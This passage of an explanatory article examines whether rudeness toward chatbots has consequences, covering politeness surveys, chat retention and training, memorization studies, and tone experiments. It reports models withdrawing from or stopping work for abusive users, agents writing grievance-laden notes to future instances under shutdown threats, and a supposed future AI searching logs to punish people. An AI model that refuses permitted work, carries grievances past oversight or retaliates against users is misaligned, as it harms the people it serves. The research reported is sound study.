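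Counting conversations instead of users can't explain the whole gap, though. In the YouGov poll, 43 percent of users said they used "please" or "thank you" always or often. If "often" means at least half the time, and everyone chats equally often, at least 21 percent of conversations should be polite. For the way of counting alone to bring that down to 6 percent, those 43 percent of users would have to account for no more than about 12 percent of conversations. Heavy users may well be curter than occasional ones, but that would be a very large difference.

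The samples differ as well. The Stanford figures cover two weeks on one company's website. Some of the polls included smart speakers, and people may say "thanks" aloud to a speaker more readily than they type it to a chatbot.

People also tend to describe themselves flatteringly. Selective memory may contribute, since a person is more likely to remember thanking a chatbot for help with a difficult letter than asking it a string of curt questions about a printer. In the 2024 poll by Talker Research, only 25 percent of Americans called themselves "functional", meaning they ask for what they want and typically leave out "please" and "thanks". That description is close to the Stanford definitions of blunt and neutral, which together cover 93 percent of the conversations.

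The classifier may also undercount politeness. It gave each conversation one label, so a user who wrote "please" once and then sent nine bare instructions could easily have been labeled blunt. TechRadar reported that people in the Tidio survey were often both polite and rude in the same conversation, which a single label can't describe. Anthropic could measure this effect by counting the conversations that contain "please" or "thank you" anywhere. Without that count, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from people overrating their manners and how much from the classifier underrating them.

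Chat logs can put an upper limit on how common precautionary politeness is, but they can't show why someone was polite, because a "thank you" from a user who fears a vengeful AI looks the same as one from a user who was raised to say it. If the labels are roughly right, at most 6 percent of these Claude conversations contain precautionary politeness in the form of courteous words. The real share is probably much lower, since most people give other reasons for their courtesy. This limit applies only to conversations, so a much larger share of users could still be polite as a precaution occasionally. A nervous user might also type an insult and delete it before sending, which none of these studies would have counted.

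## How a conversation is stored and whether it reaches later models

An insult sent to a chatbot may last for minutes or decades, depending on where copies of it end up. Suppose a user named Dana types "You're useless" to a chatbot while signed in under her own name. Her message could persist in six ways.

| Route | What persists | How long | Does it identify Dana? | Does another model read it? |
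|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the chat | As long as she uses the chat | Through her account | Only if she reopens the chat after the service changes models |
| Product memory | Notes, or passages from past chats | Usually until she deletes them | Yes | Yes, whichever model the service runs on |
| Company logs | The text of the chat | From 72 hours to no fixed limit | Usually | Safety classifiers may; later chatbots don't by default |
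| Post-training | A copy in a dataset, and tiny changes to the weights | Years for the copy, the model's lifetime for the weights | Rarely, once the company has removed the account link | Later models may train on it |
| Public web, then pretraining | A public page, and tiny changes to the weights | As long as any copy stays online or in a dataset | Yes, if she posts under her name | Yes |
| An agent's memory files | Notes in ordinary files | Until someone deletes them | Usually | Yes, whichever model runs the agent |

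The time limits come from the 2026 rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI last changed its statement on training on March 13. Google revised its Gemini privacy notice on March 27 and the accompanying questions and answers on May 5. The OpenAI and Anthropic help pages are undated, but both describe features from mid-2026.

### The open chat, saved notes and agents' files

The insult stays in the chat's context window. If Dana reopens the chat a year later, the service may be running on a newer model, which will then read the insult with the rest of the conversation. This happens only if she reopens the chat herself.

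Product memory works even if Dana doesn't go back to an old conversation. ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations on April 10, 2025, according to the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other sources it may use, including saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT doesn't keep every detail, and it searches old material only when that is likely to improve a response. It can also use the name on the account, so it doesn't have to work out who Dana is.

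Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude saves notes by topic during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives examples of what it keeps, including the user's job, projects, and the people in their life. Manners aren't among the examples. The closest is "communication preferences and working style", so Dana's outburst might at most leave a note that she likes short answers and dislikes repeating herself. She can check in Claude's settings, which show everything it has saved. ChatGPT's memory summary is a less reliable way to check, because OpenAI warns that it may leave things out.

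Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete the memories saved from it, which the user has to delete separately. In Gemini, deleting a past chat stops the service from using it to personalize replies, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Because these notes are stored outside the weights, they can remain when the company replaces the model. The next model behind ChatGPT could therefore receive notes that an earlier model helped write under the same account. Product memory can meet the first three of the four conditions by itself because it records something, passes it to a later system and identifies the person. It works only within one product unless the user moves the notes elsewhere. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other AI services. Google saves imported memories and chats with the user's other Gemini activity and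 may also use them for training.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file editor, often need notes too. A coding agent may write a file about a project so it can resume work the next day. Any model that later runs the agent can read the file, and the file's owner can read, edit or delete it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares its memory with ordinary Claude chats when it runs in the cloud but doesn't use that memory when it runs on the user's computer. An insult typed during a Cowork task in the cloud could therefore affect later chats only if it led Claude to save a note.

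### What companies keep and what users can switch off

Chatbot companies also store the chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted Claude chats. Google deletes Gemini chats automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

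| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours |
| Training on personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
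| Copy that can outlive deletion | Chats already separated from the account | Training copies, for up to 5 years | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |

All three companies make exceptions for security and legal reasons. A court order in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI made the company keep chats that users had deleted. That obligation ended in September 2025. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. If Dana's messages were abusive enough to be flagged, Anthropic could still have their scores after deleting the text.

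Anthropic and Google also keep a chat longer if the user clicks the thumbs-down button. Anthropic keeps data from such feedback for five years. Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and collects the user's last 24 hours of chats along with it, even if Keep Activity is off. People who have just sworn at a chatbot are presumably more likely than average to click thumbs down, so rude exchanges may be overrepresented in this data.

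Dana can switch off memory, training, or the saving of chats. Turning off memory stops notes from reaching new chats but doesn't delete the notes. Turning off training keeps new chats out of future training sets, but the company still stores them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a ChatGPT opt-out that covers new conversations. Chats from business accounts aren't used for training by default. In Gemini, turning off Keep Activity stops both long-term saving and training, except for chats sent as feedback.

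A temporary chat avoids all three. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on them while they stay temporary. Claude's equivalent is the incognito chat, which Anthropic also doesn't use for training, according to its article *Use incognito chats*. On a company account, though, incognito chats still appear in the data exports available to the account's owners, so Dana's boss could read the insult.

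Companies may use some chat data regardless of a user's settings. OpenAI may still draw on earlier context in rare, high-risk situations after a user turns off memory. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company may use flagged chats to train models that detect violations. Changing a setting also doesn't remove a chat's effect from a model that the company has already trained on it.

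### What a training step does

In the simplest kind of post-training, the developer measures how well the model predicts the assistant's side of an example conversation, such as Dana's chat. The measure is called the loss:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | earlier text)

x_t is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token after reading everything before it. The Σ adds up the results for all positions. The mask m_t sets which positions count. It is usually 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the user's, because the developer wants the model to write like the assistant. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the assistant's words.

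The software then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η∇L

The gradient, ∇L, lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. The learning rate, η, is a small number that controls the size of the shift.

Suppose the example pairs Dana's "You're useless" with the reply "Which step failed?", and the model gives the reply's three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is −(log 0.5 + log 0.2 + log 0.8), or about 2.53 with natural logarithms. If a training step, exaggerated here for illustration, raised the probabilities to 0.52, 0.23 and 0.81, the loss would fall to about 2.33.

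Dana's words add nothing to this sum because their mask is 0. They are still part of the "earlier text", so the training step makes "Which step failed?" a more likely reply to an insult about a printer. Anyone who later sends a similar message may get that reply. The step doesn't create an entry for Dana. It adjusts weights that also encode what the model learned from every other example. If her name wasn't in the chat, nothing in the calculation refers to her.

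Training on a bad reply could make a model behave worse. If the reply had been "Fix it yourself, then", the training step would have made sulky replies more likely, and training on some kinds of text can also change a model's general character. But those replies would go to anyone who wrote something similar, and Dana would be no more likely to get one than a stranger who had never used the service before.

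Some developers may also set the mask to 1 for the user's words, so the model learns to predict what frustrated people type. This is closer to learning a grievance against a person, but the text would still have to identify that person. Under either setting, the model can memorize a name that appears often enough next to the same words.

### Ratings and rewards

Much post-training doesn't use a ready-made reply. Anthropic describes a process in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and human reviewers judge them on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. In a simple version of the update, the software changes the weights like this:

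new weights = old weights + η(r − b)∇log p(reply | prompt)

The reward r is the reply's score, and b is a baseline such as the average score. Training makes replies that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose Dana's insult is the prompt and the model writes four replies, which reviewers score 9, 6, 4 and 1. The average is 5, so training makes the model more likely to write replies like the first two and less likely to write replies like the others, with the strongest effect from the 9 and the 1. How the model learns to respond to insults therefore depends on which replies the reviewers reward. If they preferred replies that rebuked rude users, training would produce a model that rebuked them. Dana's thumbs-down works the same way, since it and the reviewers' scores all rate the replies rather than Dana.

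Developers can also train a model with rewards assigned by a program that checks its output, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) studies models trained both on example answers and with such rewards. An insult does not affect the reward for a correct math answer, although a developer could write a program that scores the model's politeness.

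### How much one chat counts

Suppose Dana's chat is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. It would make up one part in ten billion of a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens. In a post-training set of a billion tokens, it would make up one part in a million, a share ten thousand times as large. The main post-training set for OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, contains 939,344 question-answer pairs, so a single exchange would be about one in 940,000.

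A small share of the training data can have a disproportionate influence. Text that the model predicts badly produces a larger gradient than text it already predicts well. Developers can give some data extra weight or train on it several times. Order also matters, because later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training. Many similar examples push the weights in the same direction, so rude users may well influence later models collectively. A hundred thousand angry chats could shape how a model handles anger even if no single chat had a noticeable effect.

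In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tiny share of the training text can affect a model. They trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with extra passages, including made-up biographies, and varied how often each passage appeared. The passages averaged about 98 tokens, so sixteen copies made up about one part in 64 million of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens. After sixteen copies, the larger of their two model sizes could supply a missing personal detail with close to 100 percent accuracy if the tester gave it most of the other facts. Each biography's share of the corpus was far smaller than Dana's share of the billion-token set, but the model learned the details because the passage was repeated.

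### When models memorize text word for word

Carlini and colleagues published early measurements of such memorization in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 they defined "eidetic memorization", in which a prompt gets a model to reproduce a string from its training data exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) explains that they also proposed a stricter version for strings that appear in no more than a given number of training examples, since reproducing something rare is more worrying than reproducing a famous quotation. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes later findings that repeating text in training reliably makes models more likely to reproduce it, and that larger models need fewer repetitions.

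Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked whether it continued the excerpt word for word. Excerpts that had appeared fewer than eight times produced no exact match longer than 50 tokens. After eight appearances, the largest model matched 50 tokens for two of 500 excerpts. After 128 appearances, it matched 8,000 tokens for 248 of the 500. The smallest model's longest match was 7,000 tokens, for only one excerpt.

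Commercial models are much bigger, and some have memorized a great deal. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Cooper points out that memorized text is present in the weights in some form. OpenAI's claim in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on" is therefore too strong, though it fairly describes what usually happens to text a model has seen once. Anthropic's wording, that models "do not store text like a database", is easier to defend.

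Dana's chat would normally appear only once in training data, unlike Harry Potter, which exists online in many copies, and companies try to remove duplicates. "You're useless" is also too short for anyone to show that a model had memorized her use of it. The usual standard for such a claim is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because models can produce shorter phrases by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with Wikipedia passages in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. One model correctly produced ten-token endings it had never seen about 24 percent as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the endings it seemed to have memorized were guesses.

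Wei and colleagues' experiment with chat logs is the most relevant to Dana. They gave the speakers in a set of dialogues random usernames, added the dialogues to a model's training text and tested whether the model could connect a username with a description of the person. The model did little better than chance at picking the right description for a username from ten options. Its best result at picking the username for a description was 34 percent, against 10 percent for guessing, with chats that appeared 64 times in the training text. So a model can learn a link between a person and their chats through training, but the link was weak even under conditions far more favorable to it than Dana's case, in which her chat appears once and without her user ID.

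The same team found that a model could entirely forget text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Developers can also reduce memorization on purpose. Apertus, a family of open models from 2025, was trained with a loss that skips scattered tokens, which amounts to setting m_t to 0 for those tokens. The models are therefore never trained to predict every token in a passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports no word-for-word memorization of test passages, even after 128 exposures.

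However, these tests can miss text that a model has memorized but that no prompt has yet drawn out. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the model had memorized book passages it would produce far too rarely for anyone to see. Post-training data can also be extracted, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* shows that the special markers that separate the speakers in a chat can help elicit it. The research makes it very unlikely that a single chat leaves a retrievable record in the weights, but it can't rule it out for every chat.

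If Dana posted the chat on a forum under her own name, a company could collect it for pretraining, in which models normally learn to predict all the words, including hers. OpenAI uses public forum posts, though it filters out hate speech and tries to remove duplicates and some personal information. Anthropic may reuse the same training material for newer versions of its models. If thousands of people quoted the post and named her, a later model might well be able to connect her with what she wrote, as has happened to a few people named in much larger public stories. An AI with web search could also read the post without being trained on it.

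### A later system that searches old logs

A future AI could also find private chats by searching the stored logs directly, however little each chat had affected its weights in training. When a paying user asks Claude about an old conversation, the software already searches that user's past chats and puts the relevant passages into the context window. Extending the search to everyone's chats would mostly require access to them. Finding the rude ones would not be hard, since a language model has already labeled the tone of a quarter of a million Claude conversations for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*.

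The search's results would depend on when it happened. Suppose Dana sends her insult in December 2026 and never deletes anything. Under the default settings, Google would delete her saved Gemini chat by mid-2028, but it could keep a copy that a human reviewer had read, unlinked from her account, until about the end of 2029. Anthropic could keep a training copy until late 2031. Her saved ChatGPT conversation would stay in her account indefinitely. A system that gained access in 2028 would find most of these records, and one that gained access in 2040 could still read the ChatGPT conversation and see that it was hers.

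Removing the account link may not make a chat anonymous. The chat can mention the user's employer, street and children's school, and a capable system could combine these details with public information to identify the user. Anthropic and OpenAI try to filter personal details out of training data, but no filter catches everything. A year of chats about work and family could contain enough to identify someone, though a single complaint about a printer probably would not.

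The time limits are also company policies, which can change. In 2025 Anthropic asked existing consumer users to choose by October 8 whether to allow training on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so someone who reopened an old conversation could bring it under the new rules. Anthropic's policy also allows personal data to be transferred in a merger or bankruptcy, so the owner of a later system could inherit records from a company that no longer exists.

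An ordinary saved chat already meets two of the four conditions, because the record exists and it identifies the person. A later system could read the chat only if someone gave it access or it gained access itself. The companies' published rules don't provide for letting a future chatbot search everyone's logs for insults, and the companies would have commercial and legal reasons not to allow it. But an AI able and willing to punish millions of people might also be able to break into a database, so the chance of access is higher in the scenario people fear than it is today.

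Deletion is a stronger barrier, because even a very capable system can't search records that no longer exist. Dana would need to delete the chat and any memory made from it, then wait about 30 days, and this would work only if the company had no other copy. Deleting all her chats would also remove the record of her politeness.

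## Experiments on how models respond to rude and polite users

An insult in a company's logs can hurt the person who typed it only if some system acts on it. Researchers can be rude to current models under controlled conditions and record how they respond, but nobody can test what a future AI would do.

### Five messages of worsening abuse

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 448 scripted conversations, each with five user messages. They ran the tests in July 2026. In 384 conversations, the user began with a harmless request in a neutral tone and grew more hostile with every message, progressing to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and then sustained abuse. The requests involved coding, factual questions, planning and writing, with two scripts for each. The team ran every script three times in English and three times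 in Chinese, for a total of 48 escalating conversations per model. In the other 64 conversations, the user stayed frustrated throughout but never insulted the model.

The team distinguished between reactions to abuse that people might all describe as "refusing". In hard disengagement, the model states unconditionally that it won't continue and offers no way to resume. Soft withdrawal is any other step back from the task, such as pausing while offering to resume. The team also recorded whether the model offered further help, whether it did any work on a task, and whether it objected to the user's tone. Three other language models judged each reply without a label showing which model had written it, and the majority decided.

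The table shows how many of each model's 48 replies to the final, most abusive message fell into each category. A reply can count in more than one column.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did some work | Objected to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
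| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Fable 5 never closed a conversation for good and always offered further help, but it did some work in only 7 of its 48 final replies. Gemini did some work in 6, so someone who needed code fixed at that moment would have done about as badly with either model. Unlike Gemini, Claude always told the user how to get help again. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44 replies and objected to the tone in 36, which shows that a model can object to abuse and keep working.

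Models rarely left a conversation without repeated abuse. Hard disengagement occurred in none of the 1,152 replies to the first three messages, 4 of the 384 replies to the fourth, and 62 of the 384 replies to the fifth. Dana's "You're useless" is about as hostile as the third message in these scripts, so a single outburst like hers would be unlikely to end a conversation. Frustration without insults rarely ended one either. In the two scripts that allow a comparison, hard disengagement occurred in 1 of 64 conversations with a frustrated user and 11 of 96 with an abusive one. The two groups of messages also differed in wording and variety, so insults may not account for the whole difference.

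The models couldn't end the conversation, because the researchers sent the fifth message regardless of the reply to the fourth. In three of the four conversations where a model had announced that it was leaving, its next reply wasn't another hard disengagement. Four cases are very few, but they show no sign of a lasting refusal to deal with that user.

Language made little difference overall. Hard disengagement occurred in 30 of 192 final replies in English and 32 of 192 in Chinese.

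These counts are imprecise because each model had only 48 conversations. A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent, and Gemini's count of 24 with a rate of 36 to 64 percent. Gemini's lead didn't depend on one script, since its rate stayed between 45 and 57 percent when the team left out each script in turn. The figures for soft withdrawal are less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement with human coders was 0.84 for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The judges also saw only one user message and its reply, which made it hard to tell when a model was working on a request from earlier in the conversation.

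The experiment measured withdrawal and had no category for retaliation. The judges didn't record whether a model insulted or threatened the user in return. They also didn't check whether the work was correct, so a reply with deliberately broken code would have counted as "did some work". No memory carried over between conversations, so no model had the chance to treat a user worse in a later one. Some of the replies seem more like obeying an order to go away than punishing rudeness. One of Gemini's typical endings was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and it never objected to the tone.

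The results show that abusive users can get less help. That may contribute a little to the lower resolution rate that Searchable found for insulting users, although few people keep up the abuse for as long as it lasts in these scripts.

They also show how quickly models' responses to abuse can change. The team tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same month. GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 of its final replies and never disengaged, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did some work in 12 and disengaged in 15. The difference could come from the models' weights or from instructions and filters that the provider adds. Either way, an AI in 2040 may not treat rude people as its predecessors did.

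### Whether rude users get worse answers

A model could also keep working for a rude user but do the work badly. To test this, researchers add polite and rude openings to the same questions and count the correct answers. This avoids a problem with comparing real conversations, where people are often rude because the chatbot has already failed.

The Tokyo team that published early work on this in 2024 recommended "moderate politeness", as quoted in Scientific American, but their results for GPT-4 hardly support that. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reports that in the team's tests, GPT-4 answered between 74 and 79 percent of the questions correctly across eight levels of politeness, with 76.5 percent for the rudest wording and 75.8 percent for the most polite. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did worse with the rudest wording, which called the model a scumbag.

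Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were ruder, contrary to the usual advice to be polite. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help and gave each one five openings, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o's score rose steadily from 80.8 percent with the most polite opening to 84.8 percent with the rudest.

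The gap between the extremes is 4 percentage points, or two questions out of 50. The researchers ran the test ten times and found the gap statistically significant, but all ten runs used the same 50 questions. The repeated runs show that GPT-4o's answers to those questions are fairly stable, but not that rudeness would help with a different set. If tone has no general effect but happens to change two answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, both changes will go in the same direction half the time.

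The result also didn't hold when the same researchers ran the 50 questions again in February 2026. GPT-4o did almost equally well with very polite and very rude openings, and worst with neutral ones, which had previously been in the middle. They reported this in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026).

| Opening | Correct in the 2025 test | Correct in February 2026 |
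|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

### Why the experiments disagree

An experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School shows how easily a small test can mislead. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They asked every question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question".

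The wording could make a large difference on individual questions. "Please" scored about 60 percentage points higher than "I order you" on one question and about 60 points lower on another. Over all 198 questions, these differences nearly canceled out. The team compared the two wordings in six ways, using three pass marks for each model, and found a significant difference in only one, where GPT-4o mini scored about 6 points higher with "please". Removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a bigger effect than tone. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by about 9 points.

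Suppose a change of wording typically moves the score on a question by 20 points, up as often as down. The average over 50 questions would then usually move by about 3 points (20/√50) by chance, and the average over 570 questions by less than 1 point (20/√570). A 4-point gap on 50 questions would not be unusual, and another 50 questions could easily reverse it.

Larger tests mostly find smaller effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) put 1,446 questions from six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT and Llama. When the team combined the subjects, most of the significant effects disappeared. Testing three tones against each other in six subjects for three models takes 54 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would be significant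 by chance even if tone had no effect.

But some effects are too large to be due to chance. In their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the openings. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) again tested the same four models on 570 questions, with new openings of roughly equal length. It also told the models to reason step by step, whereas the instructions printed in the earlier paper ask for only a letter. The table shows how many percentage points each tone gained or lost compared with a neutral opening.

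| Model | Test | Flattery | Polite | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | July | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | May | −4.3 | −1.3 | −4.4 | −11.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | July | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | May | −10.4 | +2.1 | −3.9 | −6.7 |
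| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | July | −1.4 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −1.2 |

The results don't match what one would expect if models repaid people according to how they behave. GPT-5 nano's 11-point drop in accuracy under threats looks like the best evidence that hostility leads to worse answers, and a model that gave wrong answers to punish threats would produce a drop like this. But such a model should also have given flatterers good answers, and flattery lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy as much as insults did. Flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy more than threats did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was most accurate when threatened.

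Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may affect how much reasoning a model does, and that threats may set off safety checks in GPT-5 nano. They acknowledge that this is speculative. A simpler possibility is that any emotional text unrelated to the question can distract a small model, especially one that has to answer with a single letter. The July test fits this explanation, since GPT-5 nano's drop vanished when the model could reason first. But the researchers also changed the openings in that test, so it's unclear which change made the difference.

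The wording of an opening can also affect results for reasons that have little to do with tone. In the July test, three of the four models wrote their shortest replies to the rude opening, which began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." This included an instruction to be brief, so a polite request for a short answer might have had the same effect.

There is some reason to expect rude prompts to get worse answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the early Tokyo findings to training text in which rudeness and failed cooperation tend to occur together. On a web forum, for example, someone who insults the people answering will probably get worse help, and a model trained on such threads might imitate this. Even so, the disagreements between results are easier to understand if each result applies only to the model, wording, questions and way of answering that were tested.

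All of these accuracy tests used models that were small, cheap or a year or two old in 2026. GPT-5 nano got more than 99 percent of the easier set of 50 questions right in every tone, so those questions were too easy to reveal much effect of tone. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a model puts less effort into an essay or a long programming job when the user swears at it.

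### The claim that courtesy improves output by 30 percent

These experiments don't support the claim that courtesy improves a chatbot's output by up to 30 percent. In the first test by Dobariya and Kumar, GPT-4o answered 82.2 percent of the neutral questions correctly, so a 30 percent improvement would have meant a score of 107 percent. In the 570-question tests, the biggest gain from an ordinary polite opening was 2.1 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it wasn't statistically significant. The words "up to" make the claim harder to refute, because "please" did raise the score on one of the Wharton questions by about 60 points, but "I order you" also produced gains of up to 60 points.

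Courtesy could still improve answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored the quality of 22,500 written replies from five models. They gave each model 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, presenting each prompt after a polite conversation, after an impolite one, and with no earlier conversation. Polite prompts raised the average quality score by at most 11 percent. English prompts worked best when courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when deferential, and Spanish prompts when assertive.

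Even the 11 percent may overstate how much more help polite users get, because the score combined eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. A model that replied rudely to a rude user would lose points for toxicity even if its advice were just as good.

The difference is closer to 30 percent when measured by the amount of information in a reply, but courtesy doesn't seem to be the cause. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) describes 18,000 simulated chats in which one language model played a cook and another played a kitchen assistant. The researchers based most of the cooks' styles on 30 real conversations and added a rude cook who used lines such as "You idiot". They counted the separate facts in the assistant's replies at each step of a recipe.

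Cooks who asked the assistant many questions got 21 to 38 percent more facts than cooks who mostly typed things like "next". The first group sometimes thanked the assistant but rarely said "please". Their additional questions would be enough to explain the extra facts, without any effect from politeness.

Comparing the polite cook with the rude one is a better test of courtesy. Depending on the model, the polite cook got between 4 percent fewer and 8 percent more facts than the rude cook. The rude cook's replies were 16 to 32 percent longer, so the extra words added few facts. In these simulations, the polite cook also got 26 to 49 percent more facts per unit of electricity, an unexpected answer to the X user who asked Altman about the electricity cost of "please" and "thank you". The abstract describes the largest of these gaps as 48 percent fewer facts for the rude cook, but the paper's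 figures put it at 33 percent. All three models were small, so the savings may not apply to the much larger ones behind popular chatbots.

### Overworked agents that leave notes

The experiments so far test how a model treats someone while the rude words are still in its context window. The fear of retaliation concerns a later system, so it matters more whether treating one AI badly can change how another behaves. An experiment by Hall, Imas and Nguyen in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* comes closer to testing this. Free Systems, a research lab founded by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, published it.

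The team told each model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarize a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

| What varied | Better treatment | Worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The manager accepted the summary quickly, with clear feedback | The manager rejected adequate work over five or six rounds without explaining why |
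| Pay | Everyone earned the same | Pay was unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-run system |
| Manager | Respectful and cooperative | Curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences | A warning that poor workers might be "shut down and replaced" |

Afterward, each model rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Models that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system they worked under. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally a fairly large effect and suggests that its answers otherwise varied little. Agreement that "society needs radical restructuring" changed most. Sonnet also became more favorable to labor unions and to the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models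 didn't.

Neither the manager's tone nor pay made a big difference to the models' answers, but having to redo work repeatedly without useful feedback did. A polite user could cause the same repetition by writing "Could you please try again?" over and over. The result on tone matters more for precautionary politeness than the headline result does, because a curt manager is the closest thing in the experiment to a user who never says "please".

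The team then ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions to see whether the change could outlast a context window. They asked each model to write a note for a "future instance" of itself working in a different setting. New sessions received these notes and did the easy version of the work. Models given a note from an overworked predecessor still expressed more discontent than those given one from a well-treated predecessor. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions.

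Bad treatment in one session can therefore affect what a model says in another, even though the weights haven't changed. Product memory and agents' files make this possible. In terms of the four conditions, a note recorded the treatment and reached a later AI system. But the experiment didn't test whether that system could identify the person responsible or would treat that person differently. In the later sessions, the model expressed doubts about the system in general. If such doubts did affect its work, the harm would fall on whoever used the agent next, so being polite yourself offers little protection if someone else has overworked it.

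The researchers' procedure also made transmission between sessions likely, because they asked for a note about what the model had "noticed, learned, or realized" and gave it to the next session. An ordinary coding agent's notes might contain only a file's location and the command that runs the tests. Some of the models' writing also showed signs that they had detected that they were in a study, which could have affected their answers.

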